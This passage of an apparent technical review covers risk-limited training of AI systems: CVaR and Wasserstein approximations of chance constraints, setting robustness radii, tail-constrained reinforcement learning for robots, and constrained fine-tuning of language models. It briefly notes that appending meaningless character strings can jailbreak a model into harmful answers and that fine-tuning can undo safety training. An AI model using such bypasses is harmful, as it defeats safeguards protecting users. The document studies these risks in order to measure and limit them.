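In *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022) analyze replacing the chance constraint with CVaR and requiring the CVaR limit to hold for every distribution in the Wasserstein set. For a single linear requirement, the resulting condition has the same form as before, except that the distances are signed. A safe sample counts as before, while an unsafe one counts as minus the distance it would have to move to become safe.

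In the example, suppose the unsafe sample lies 0.3 inside the unsafe set. The sum falls from 1 to 0.7, and the largest permitted radius falls from 0.01 to 0.007. If the sample lies 1.5 inside, the sum is negative and the policy fails at every radius, even though only one sample in 100 is unsafe. Chen and colleagues call this a fictitious saving, as if moving an unsafe sample closer to safety could offset moving other samples into the unsafe set.

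Whether this is a defect depends on why the developer chose CVaR, since a deep violation may well deserve extra weight. If only the frequency of violations matters, the approximation is still exact in two cases. The first is when no sample is unsafe at the best decision, because there are then no negative distances. The second is when α is at most 1/N, because the robust chance constraint then rules out any unsafe sample. With 1,000 samples, the second case covers every α up to 0.1%.

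Outside these situations the approximation can be arbitrarily poor. In an example simplified from Chen and colleagues, a planner wants the smallest capacity between 0.1 and 0.7 that leads to shortages in at most 5% of cases. Demand is 1 in 4% of cases and 0 in the rest, so every permitted capacity meets the chance constraint and the best choice is 0.1. But average demand in the worst 5% of cases is 0.8, so CVaR requires a capacity of at least 0.8, which is not permitted, and a larger sample does not help.

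When several requirements must hold together, the usual alternative to CVaR is to divide the allowed failure rate α among them. This can fail where CVaR succeeds. For example, if α is 5% and two requirements both fail in the same 4% of cases, their joint failure rate is within the limit. But however the 5% is divided, at least one requirement is allowed 2.5% or less, so it fails its own test. For mean-variance sets, CVaR with the right scaling never does worse than dividing α. For Wasserstein sets, neither method is reliably better.

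The exact theorem is useful even when it can't be optimized over directly, because checking a given decision takes only a sorted list of distances. The ALSO-X method finds the decision with the smallest expected excess for a given budget, applies this exact test, and lowers the budget if the decision passes. In some examples it finds the best decision where CVaR finds none, though the reverse also happens.

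### What could distance between prompts mean?

Prompts have no natural unit of distance, as positions and prices do, and the theory allows the developer to use any distance. The choice matters a great deal because a Wasserstein set treats cases that are close together as likely substitutes for each other.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of harm, though it is easy to count. Changing "adult" to "child" in a question about the safe dose of a medicine may make the old answer dangerous, while the right answer stays the same if the whole question is translated into French. Distance can instead be measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings handle paraphrases and translations better, but the network makes errors too, and the unit of distance is arbitrary. If a new version of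 the network doubles every distance, the same r covers half as much change.

A distance is useful for this purpose if harm changes gradually along it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suggest that such a distance may be hard to find. Adding a meaningless string of characters to a request can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, even though the request still means the same thing.

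Applying the nearest-samples theorem also requires the distance from each prompt to the closest unsafe one. A formula gives this distance for a linear requirement. For a language model, the developer has to search for a nearby prompt that elicits harm, which gives only an upper limit on the true distance. If the search finds an unsafe prompt at 0.4 when another lies at 0.1, the estimated sum of distances is too large and the policy may pass a test it should fail. Better attacks can only lower this estimate. Because responses are random, the developer must also decide what makes a prompt unsafe, perhaps an elicitation probability above some level.

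The framework offers some ways around the difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues allow the cost of a move to be infinite, so a developer could permit paraphrases and forbid changes of topic. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, another measure they cover, combines small movements with a little arbitrary contamination. Within a radius r, every case may move by up to r, and a further share r may become anything. The worst violation rate is then at most

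(share of samples within a distance r of an unsafe case) + r

The developer can choose the unit of distance so that r corresponds to a sensible amount of paraphrasing. If three of 100 prompts have an unsafe paraphrase and r is 1%, the bound is 4%. The bound requires only a yes-or-no answer for each prompt, not an exact distance, though a weak search can still miss an unsafe paraphrase.

A developer who has no credible way to measure distance between prompts can set the distance between any two different prompts to 1. The Wasserstein distance then becomes total variation, and the nearest-samples condition reduces to p + r ≤ α. This may be the more honest choice for text, because the developer doesn't have to claim that some prompts resemble each other more than others. The radius r is also then a share of traffic, which people can discuss without knowing anything about embeddings.

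### How large should the set be?

The radius r can allow for sampling error, which arises because the nominal distribution comes from limited data, and for distribution shift after release. More data reduces only the sampling error, so a rule that shrinks r with every new case is suitable only when r is meant to cover that error.

The most demanding way to allow for sampling error is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with probability 1 − δ. For Wasserstein sets, this works well in a few dimensions but very badly in many. If the true cases are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, turning the true distribution into the sample means moving every point of the cube to some sampled case, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance to the nearest sampled case. That average shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of sampled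 cases. Halving it takes four times the data in two dimensions, about 1,000 times in ten, and about 10³⁰ times in a hundred. Embeddings often have more than a hundred dimensions, but real prompts do not fill the space evenly, so the problem is less severe for them.

The guarantee can hold even if the set does not contain the true distribution. It only requires that the worst cost in the set be at least as high as the true cost of the policy that training selects. This condition concerns one number rather than the whole distribution, and the sampling error in that number typically shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension. Kuhn and colleagues call this the critical rate. If the allowance for robustness shrinks faster, sampling error dominates it, and if it shrinks more slowly, the geometry of the set determines the result.

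Xue, Sun and Yurochkin use this idea in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* to set the radius for a limit on the mean. They start from a problem with minimizing a loss subject to a limit on the average cost in the sample. Training uses up any slack in the constraint, so the sample average ends at the limit, and in large samples the true average exceeds the limit about half the time.

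Their remedy is a set based on the χ² divergence, the average squared difference between 1 and the factor by which each case becomes more or less likely. Over a χ² set of radius r, the worst mean is approximately the sample mean plus √r standard deviations. Setting r = z²/N, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ, turns this into

(sample mean of C) + z · (standard deviation of C) / √N ≤ τ

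For δ = 5%, z is 1.645, so the radius is about 2.7/N. With 1,000 cases and a standard deviation of 6, the margin below the threshold is 0.31. This margin is far smaller than those of the mean-variance rule because it protects the average cost against sampling error but does not limit the cost of individual cases.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on census data, training a classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint limited the difference between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women. Across 100 repetitions, ordinary training met the constraint on test data about half the time, while the calibrated version met it with close to the intended probability for targets from 60% to 95%. At the 95% target, the classifier made only about 2% more errors than with ordinary training. This seems to be a relative increase, since the error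 rate was near 16% throughout.

The result holds in the limit of large samples, and its assumptions include a smooth cost and a unique best solution, which large neural networks do not normally have. It is also harder to satisfy several constraints at once. Two independent constraints that each hold with probability 95% hold together with probability about 90%. The normal approximation is also weak for rare violations, where the likelihood set is safer. If the sample contains no violations, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no cost is zero, and so is the margin.

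A more empirical way to choose r is to train a policy at each of several radii and keep the smallest radius whose policy meets the constraint on held-out data. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts of the data held out. Xue and colleagues object that such tuning does not let the user precisely control the probability of violating the constraint. Each radius also requires at least one more training run. If the developer splits the data at random, the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the rest, so the chosen radius reflects sampling error but not distribution shift. It is better to hold out the most recent month of data, or all the prompts from one country or group of users.

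Past shift is a reasonable starting point for estimating future shift. If medical questions rose from 2% to 3% of prompts last year and nothing else changed, the KL divergence was about 0.002. A developer can compare this with the largest radius at which a policy still meets its violation limit. A policy with a nominal violation rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.5% passes up to a KL radius of about 0.004, so it could withstand roughly twice last year's divergence. This comparison is easier to defend than a radius picked in advance, but past shifts may include nothing like the arrival of organized attackers.

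Tsang and Shehadeh (2024) propose a different control in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*. They keep the ambiguity set fixed and combine its worst mean with the nominal one:

(1 − w) · (mean under the nominal distribution) + w · (worst mean in the set)

The weight w runs from 0, which means full trust in the data, to 1, which is ordinary DRO. A violation rate is the mean of a yes-or-no cost, so the formula also applies to chance constraints. If a policy has a nominal violation rate of 0.1% and a worst-case rate of 0.8%, and the limit is 0.5%, it fails at w = 1 and passes at w = 0.5, where the combined rate is about 0.46%.

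Tsang and Shehadeh argue for the compromise on the grounds that worst-case distributions are often implausible. Many of them put all their probability on a handful of points, like the two costs in the mean-variance example, even when the true distribution is spread out. Tsang and Shehadeh also prove that, under mild assumptions, some weight makes the estimate of the best achievable objective unbiased. This offers limited reassurance about a safety limit, because an unbiased estimate can still be too low about half the time. The weight is more useful for stating how much reward the developer will give up for protection against distributions that may never occur. Tsang and Shehadeh acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of how conservative a robust decision is, so a developer who sets w at 0.5 still has to judge the result by what the policy does.

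## Reinforcement learning with a limit on bad episodes

In many reinforcement learning problems, harm builds up over an episode, so the cost C in the constraint is a total over hundreds of actions. A tail limit applies to that total, but training changes individual actions, so the algorithm has to identify which actions make bad episodes more likely.

An expected-cost constraint is fairly simple to train with. The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, so a network called a critic can learn to predict the average cost still to come after each action, and training makes actions with high predicted costs less likely. The violation probability and CVaR don't split into sums this way.

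### Bringing the tail into training

The smallest change is to keep the Lagrange multiplier λ and give it a different measurement. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, record the total costs of recent episodes and update the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (CVaR of recent episodes − τ))

In the earlier example of a hundred episodes, with a mean of 10 and a CVaR of 100, the ordinary multiplier fell by 0.15 per update. With the same step size, the CVaR multiplier rises by 0.75.

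If the critic predicts only the average cost, raising the penalty weight λ does not single out the actions that lead to bad episodes. Suppose one action always adds 1 to the cost and another adds 100 one time in a hundred. Both add 1 on average, so training penalizes them equally whatever the value of λ. Keswani and colleagues therefore train a critic that predicts the whole distribution of the remaining cost. Given a state, an action and a probability such as 0.95, it outputs the cost that the rest of the episode should stay below with that probability. Averaging its outputs for probabilities between 1 − α and 1 gives an estimate of CVaR, and training penalizes the policy by λ times this estimate.

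The multiplier uses measured costs because a critic that underestimated the tail would keep the multiplier too low. The critic's errors matter more for rarer tails. If e is the root-mean-square error of its predictions across all probabilities, the error in CVaR can be as large as e/√α, which is about three times e at α = 10% and ten times e at 1%.

This method had the lowest average cost on seven of ten simulated robot tasks with a threshold of 25, including one tie. But Keswani and colleagues compare only average episode costs, so it is unclear whether the highest-cost episodes improved. In a driving simulator, no method met the threshold of 0.1.

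In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) train five critics to predict average cost instead of estimating the tail. Each critic learns from a different random selection of the data, and actions on which the critics disagree are penalized. Disagreement can reveal situations that the data cover poorly, but it is a weak guide to rare harm. If all five critics correctly predict an average cost of 10, the penalty is practically zero, whether the cost is always 10 or is 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Hou and colleagues state that their penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

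Another design gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. In Sauté RL, a 2022 method that Tetteh and Fleming describe, this input starts at 1 and falls by c/τ after each step with cost c, where τ is the full budget. Once it drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward. With this input, the policy can take riskier actions early in an episode and safer ones when little of the budget is left. The aim is to keep almost every episode within τ, which is stricter than allowing violations in 5% or 10% of episodes.

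### A rule on the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess replace the chance constraint with the mean-plus-deviation rule, which is safe for any distribution with a given mean and variance. At α = 2%, the rule requires the mean to lie at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of an episode's cost, their algorithm Canary, formerly called VaR-CPO, requires

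B = (1/α − 1) · σ² − (τ − μ)² ≤ 0, with μ ≤ τ

The variance depends on the average of C², and the square of a total is not the total of the squares. To get around this, the algorithm tracks y, the cost accumulated before the current step. If the current step costs c, then

C² = the sum over all steps of (c² + 2 · y · c)

For step costs of 1, 2 and 3, the terms are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 36, the square of the total cost of 6. Once the state includes y, a critic can predict this sum as it would any other cost.

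One update goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average C and C². These averages give μ, σ² and B.
2. Use three critics, for reward, cost and squared cost, to estimate how much better or worse each action was than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state.
3. From these estimates, compute the gradients of the expected reward, of μ and of the average of C² with respect to the policy's weights. Call them g, b and b₂. The gradient of B is then (1/α − 1) · b₂ + 2 · (τ − μ/α) · b.
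4. Find the change in weights s that maximizes g · s while keeping B + (gradient of B) · s at or below zero and μ + b · s at or below τ. The change must also stay within a trust region, which contains only small changes in the policy's action probabilities, because the estimates become unreliable further away.
5. If no change in the trust region would bring the predicted mean within τ, ignore the reward and reduce the mean as much as possible. If the mean can meet its limit but B cannot, reduce B as much as possible with the mean kept within τ.
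6. Check the step against the estimates without the straight-line approximation, and shorten it if it fails.

The trust region comes from constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm that limits the mean cost. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the constraint's limit. The bound becomes infinite when costs are undiscounted, as they were in their experiments, so it gives no guarantee for those results.

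The experiments used α = 2% and 30 training runs per method on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery (τ = 150). In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards (τ = 100). In IcyLake, the agent crosses a small grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile (τ = 5.5). One comparison method applied CPO to the indicator cost, which counts violations directly. CPPO, from *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022), limits CVaR with a multiplier, and CVaR-CPO limits it with a distributional critic and a trust region.

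| Task | Method | Violation rate | Runs at or below 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO on violations | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | No constraint | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO on violations | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
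| | No constraint | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO on violations | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | No constraint | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but usually with lower reward. On EcoAnt, CPO earned two and a half times as much reward as Canary and missed the limit by one percentage point. With a target of 1% instead of 2%, CPO might have met the limit and kept much of that reward, but the comparison doesn't test this because every method had the same nominal target. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the limit in as many runs as Canary, and its higher reward could be due to chance.

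Canary also did not satisfy its own rule on two tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, where every run settled with B above zero. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the threshold on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required seven, so the inequality does not show that these policies met the 2% limit. The evidence that they did is their measured violation rate.

The same figures show why it is risky to assume a normal distribution, as the original version of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) did in 2021. Under a normal distribution, a threshold five standard deviations above the mean would be violated in about 3 of every 10 million episodes, but on PointGoal it was violated in about 1 of every 100.

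### Learning from a few bad episodes

A CVaR gradient uses only the worst share α of episodes, so at α = 5% it uses only 20 episodes from a batch of 400. Tangri and Calliess compare methods by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. With N episodes, it is proportional to 1/(αN) for CVaR and to 1/(pN) for a direct count of violations, where p is the violation rate. For the mean-and-variance rule, it is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If the cost is a robot's battery use, every episode has some, so f is 1 and a stricter α adds no noise. For harms that are absent from nearly all episodes, f is tiny and the rule loses this advantage.

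The worst episodes also contain little information about how to do well. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success" and illustrates it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step. The short path passes a zone where, in a fifth of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher average return, but a longer path has the better CVaR. In a typical batch, the worst 5% of episodes are those that met the guard or never reached the target. The algorithm discards the successful trips along the long path, so it never learns to take that path.

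Training can stop if many episodes are equally bad. Early in training on the maze, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and had the same low score. The worst 5% then score the same as the next worst, and the CVaR gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of episodes tie for worst, with α at 5% and batches of 400, the chance that training resumes within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million.

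They address this by starting with α = 100%, the ordinary mean, and lowering it gradually. They also sample difficult conditions more often, which requires some control over the training environment. Their method maximizes the CVaR of the reward. With a constraint on cost instead, the reward part of the update still learns from every episode, but the cost part has the same weakness.

Penalties on the tail can also reduce a policy's exploration. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects data with a separate policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost for uncertain actions. In a risky gridworld, this kept WCSAC from converging to a poor solution. The method is meant to produce a safe final policy and does not guarantee safety during training.

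### Why the past matters for CVaR

Suppose a tenth of episodes start badly, with a cost of 50, and the rest start with no cost. The robot then always reaches the same doorway, where it can take a shortcut that costs 40 one time in ten. The limit on CVaR at 10% is 50. If the robot takes the shortcut only after a good start, the worst tenth of episodes are still the ones that started badly, and CVaR stays at 50. If it also takes the shortcut after a bad start, 1% of episodes cost 90 and 9% cost 50, so CVaR rises to 54 and exceeds the limit. The right choice at the doorway therefore depends on the cost so far, which can't be determined from the robot's position.

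Recalculating CVaR at the doorway does not solve the problem. Suppose that after a bad start the robot must choose between the shortcut and a detour with a fixed cost of 6. Measured from the beginning of the episode, the shortcut is better, with a CVaR of 54 against 56 for the detour. Measured from the doorway, the detour is better, with a CVaR of 6 against 40 for the shortcut. Researchers call this reversal time inconsistency. Because of it, the CVaR of a whole episode, known as static CVaR, does not follow the simple rule that works for means, in which the value of a state is the immediate cost plus the average value of the next state. The distributional critic described above estimates CVaR from the current state onward, which is not the quantity the constraint limits.

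One remedy, proposed in 2015, adds a running risk level to the state. In the example, the level starts at 10% and rises to 100% after a bad start, because all episodes with that start belong to the worst tenth and only their average cost matters from then on. The level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes the calculation manageable, and many later methods used this approach. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the approach calculates a CVaR of 100, measured in reward, for a policy whose true CVaR is 0.

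Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure. The method evaluates a policy by searching for the worst way to divide the risk level among the possible next states. Because the policy chooses its actions according to the risk level, each division the search tries also changes what the policy does. Calculating the true CVaR requires searching for the worst outcomes while the policy's behaviour stays fixed. The true value can therefore be worse than the method's value but never better, so a policy that appears to meet a safety limit may violate it. Godbout and Durand also prove that in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

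Including the running total of costs in the state avoids the error. For a fixed cut-off t, the formula for CVaR is an ordinary average, so standard methods can find a policy that minimizes it using the running total, while an outer search looks for the best t. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses such a two-level scheme for constraints and proves that it finds the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions. Earlier methods, including the percentile-risk algorithms of the 2010s, guaranteed only a local optimum.

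In the classical version, the learner receives the excess max(C − t, 0) only at the end of the episode, so it has trouble telling which actions were responsible. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the signal over the episode. They work with discounted rewards, but the idea is easier to see with undiscounted costs. If y is the total before a step that costs c, the charge for that step is

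max(y + c − t, 0) − max(y − t, 0)

With a cut-off of 25 and four steps that each have a cost of 10, the new version charges the steps 0, 0, 5 and 10, which add up to the final excess of 15, whereas the classical version charges all 15 at the end. Early steps still get no immediate signal, because the charges are zero until the total cost passes the cut-off. After that, each step is charged for the excess it adds.

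The change also makes learning more stable. In the classical version, a learner restricted to bounded predictions converges to predicting zero everywhere, which is useless. The new recursion's only bounded solution is the correct one, and repeated updates approach it from any bounded starting point.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. One training run produced policies for every α from 1% to 100%. As α fell, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. The experiments stored values in a table with 5,000 possible running totals, so they do not show that the method works with neural networks. The method must also round the running total, and the bound on the resulting error is proportional to 1/α. For the same guarantee, the rounding must therefore be ten times finer at an α of 1% than at 10%.

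### Timid and still unsafe

Tetteh and Fleming studied when training can bring the tail within its limit without destroying the reward. They measured CVaR at 10% over 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a threshold of 25. They first used five standard algorithms, all designed to limit the mean, to train simulated robots to reach goals or press buttons among hazards.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% |
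|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

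Across the nine results, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the threshold. In eight of them, the mean cost over all episodes also exceeded the threshold.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints in 38 training runs. Twelve runs used a multiplier driven by the measured tail, nine used a critic for the whole cost distribution, and four included a budget in the state. The other thirteen used a critic that predicts whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Some of these combined the critic with a multiplier, and others pursued reward only where a violation seemed avoidable. On PointGoal1, tightening the constraint pushed the reward towards zero in all four families, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. They repeated the test on PointButton1 with the multiplier and the distributional critic, and CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

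These robots became timid but were still not safe. In a separate analysis of the costliest navigation episodes, violations accumulated over long stretches, which suggests that the robots stayed in hazards rather than briefly touching them on the way to a goal. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot needs to cross, making it hard to penalize harmful movement without also discouraging useful movement, but their tests do not isolate the cause.

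The results were much better in locomotion, where a robot runs and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The paper's own method, OQ-SAC, combines optimistic exploration with a distributional critic and a fixed penalty weight on cost. The table gives reward, then CVaR at 10%. An asterisk means that every run met the cost limit.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
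|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0* | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 | 2,756; 0* |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0* | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 | 1,016; 180 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9* | 2,909; 6.1* | 171; 15 | −683; 4.5* |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8* | 551; 54 | 481; 34 |

OQ-SAC met the limit in four of its five Walker2d runs and exceeded it in the other, with a CVaR of 28.3. Penalizing the mean instead of the tail, or removing the optimistic exploration, still gave safe policies on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, both simpler versions also earned more reward than the full method (1,246 and 1,162, compared with 877). The fixed penalty weight may have mattered more, since a single run on Ant with a weight that adjusted during training ended with a reward of −628.

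Ordinary Lagrangian training also succeeded in single runs when the internal limit on the mean was set below 25. With a limit of 10, SAC-Lagrangian reached a CVaR of 0 and a reward of 1,693 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, a limit of 5 gave a CVaR of 0 with both Lagrangian methods, and rewards of 1,000 and 1,319. No tested limit worked for PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah. A developer could reasonably try a lower mean limit before building a distributional critic.

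Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 evaluation episodes, OQ-SAC was safe in 100% on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and the safe episodes had median rewards above 2,900. Safe episodes on PointGoal2 earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, safe episodes with a high reward made up only 7% of the total.

This explanation is partly arithmetic, because if 90% of episodes or fewer are safe, every episode in the worst tenth exceeds the threshold, so CVaR at 10% must too. The explanation is more informative about reward. If a policy rarely completes the task safely, training has few good examples to reinforce, and giving up the task may be the easiest way to reduce the penalty.

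A test with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 gives this account mixed support.

| Hazards | Reward | Safe episodes | Reward in safe episodes | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With one hazard, safe episodes were common and earned full reward, yet the policy still failed. The penalty weight on cost stayed at 0.06 throughout, so a higher weight might have prevented this. With two hazards, the policy earned no reward and was safe 94% of the time, but its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177. Each row comes from a single training run, so the odd result for two hazards could be due to chance.

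The wider comparison has a similar weakness. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but no method did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result. Most results come from three runs, and each CVaR estimate uses the ten worst of 100 episodes. Even if none of the 100 episodes has a violation, the true violation rate could be almost 3%. If each violating episode had a cost of 500, the true CVaR at 10% would be nearly 150 instead of the measured 0.

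The PointGoal results from Tangri and Calliess fit the same pattern, despite a looser threshold of 100. The two methods that met the limit in most runs kept less than a tenth of the unconstrained reward. Before tightening a constraint, a developer could sample a few hundred episodes from an existing policy and count those that complete the task within the threshold. If hardly any do, slowing the robot down or giving it better sensors may achieve more than a stricter limit.

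## Fine-tuning language models with a limit on bad responses

Most constrained training of language models gives each response a single safety score, whereas a robot's score adds up over hundreds of actions. Using a single score makes the constraint easier to write down, but the score usually comes from a learned model or a proxy, such as the probability of a known safe answer.

### The average cost in Safe RLHF

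*Safe RLHF* established the approach of training separate reward and cost models in 2023. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learned from these labels as well as from rankings, so that zero would mark the boundary between harmful responses, which score above it, and safe ones, which score below.

The limit on expected cost was

E[C] + d ≤ 0

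where d is a margin the developer sets. The margin was meant to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely, because safe responses have negative costs. If 20% of responses have a cost of 4 and the rest have a cost of −2, the mean is −0.8. The constraint then holds at d = 0.5 even though a fifth of responses are harmful.

After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B's rate of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Crowdworkers judged these responses, which makes the result stronger evidence than scores from a learned model. However, each round also added new human judgments and prompts that had defeated the previous model, so the drop cannot be attributed to the constraint alone. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the constraint's effect better. According to GPT-4's judgments, very high and very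 low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjustable multiplier did.

The method did much worse when it started from a safer model. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Attacks then succeeded more often on all seven benchmarks, and on one of them, HarmBench, the success rate rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. This may be because the average cost started below the limit, which would have made the multiplier fall towards zero. But the training data could also be responsible, and Niu and colleagues ran the method only as a baseline for their own.

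### Training without a cost model

*Safe RLHF* requires training three models: a reward model, a cost model and the policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) requires only two. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared.

DPO relies on a formula for the best policy. Fine-tuning usually maximizes the reward minus b times the KL divergence from the starting model, which discourages large changes. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(reward/b), then rescales the results to add up to 1. We can therefore use its probabilities to infer the rewards for which it is optimal.

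Du and colleagues first train a policy π_r on the helpfulness comparisons. Let π be the best policy for reward minus λ times cost. Dividing one formula by the other gives the cost of a response y to a prompt x:

C(x, y) = (b/λ) · ln( π_r(y|x) / π(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Training can therefore adjust π until these implied costs match people's judgments of which response is more harmful, without a separate cost model.

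The full algorithm alternates between training the policy and updating λ from people's judgments of whether sampled responses are safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost exceeds its limit by at most an amount that shrinks to zero with more rounds, more judgments and enough sufficiently varied preference data. The reward lost relative to the best policy has a similar bound. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

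This guarantee covers only the mean, and its assumptions are strong. People's comparisons must follow a standard statistical model, some policy must be strictly within the limit, and the developer must know a bound on the multiplier. The proof also treats each prompt-response pair as a separate quantity to learn, and the bound it proves contains the square root of the number of pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound has no practical value for a real language model.

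Because human judgments are expensive to collect during training, the main experiments fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which turns the constraint back into a penalty. Another version started from the λ = 2 policy and adjusted λ using a cost model from the *Safe RLHF* project, which took less than an hour of further training. Both versions scored worse than the final *Safe RLHF* model on that project's test prompts but better on a set of questions about common misconceptions. The main practical gain is lower memory use, since the fixed-λ version trains on a single GPU.

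Among the other successors, High-confidence RLHF added a statistical guarantee to the limit on the mean. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### Protecting safety training from later fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model that has already had safety training, and the new data can undo it. Entesari and Fazlyab try to limit how often this happens. They take a set of prompts with known safe responses and measure how much less likely each response becomes:

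Δ = ln( probability before fine-tuning / probability after )

Δ is the increase in the model's loss on a safety example. A Δ of 0.1 means the safe response has become about 10% less likely. Fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the new task subject to Prob(Δ > τ) ≤ α, where the probability is the share of safety examples with Δ above τ.

To obtain a gradient, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of violations with a ramp:

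average of max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ α

This is the Markov surrogate described earlier, except that the developer fixes the scale in advance by choosing the slope β.

At each step, the algorithm compares the direction of ordinary training with the constraint. Let G be the left side of the inequality minus α, so that the constraint holds when G ≤ 0. Let u be the direction that reduces the task loss fastest, and v the gradient of G. The algorithm moves in the direction

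d = u − λv, where λ = max(0, (u · v + κG) / |v|²)

The product u · v is the rate at which ordinary training would raise G. For example, if a model has two weights, u = (2, 1), v = (0, 1) and G = 0, then λ = 1 and the corrected direction is (2, 0). The first weight moves as it would in ordinary training because it does not affect the constraint, and the second stays where it is. The corrected direction is the closest one to u that satisfies the condition.

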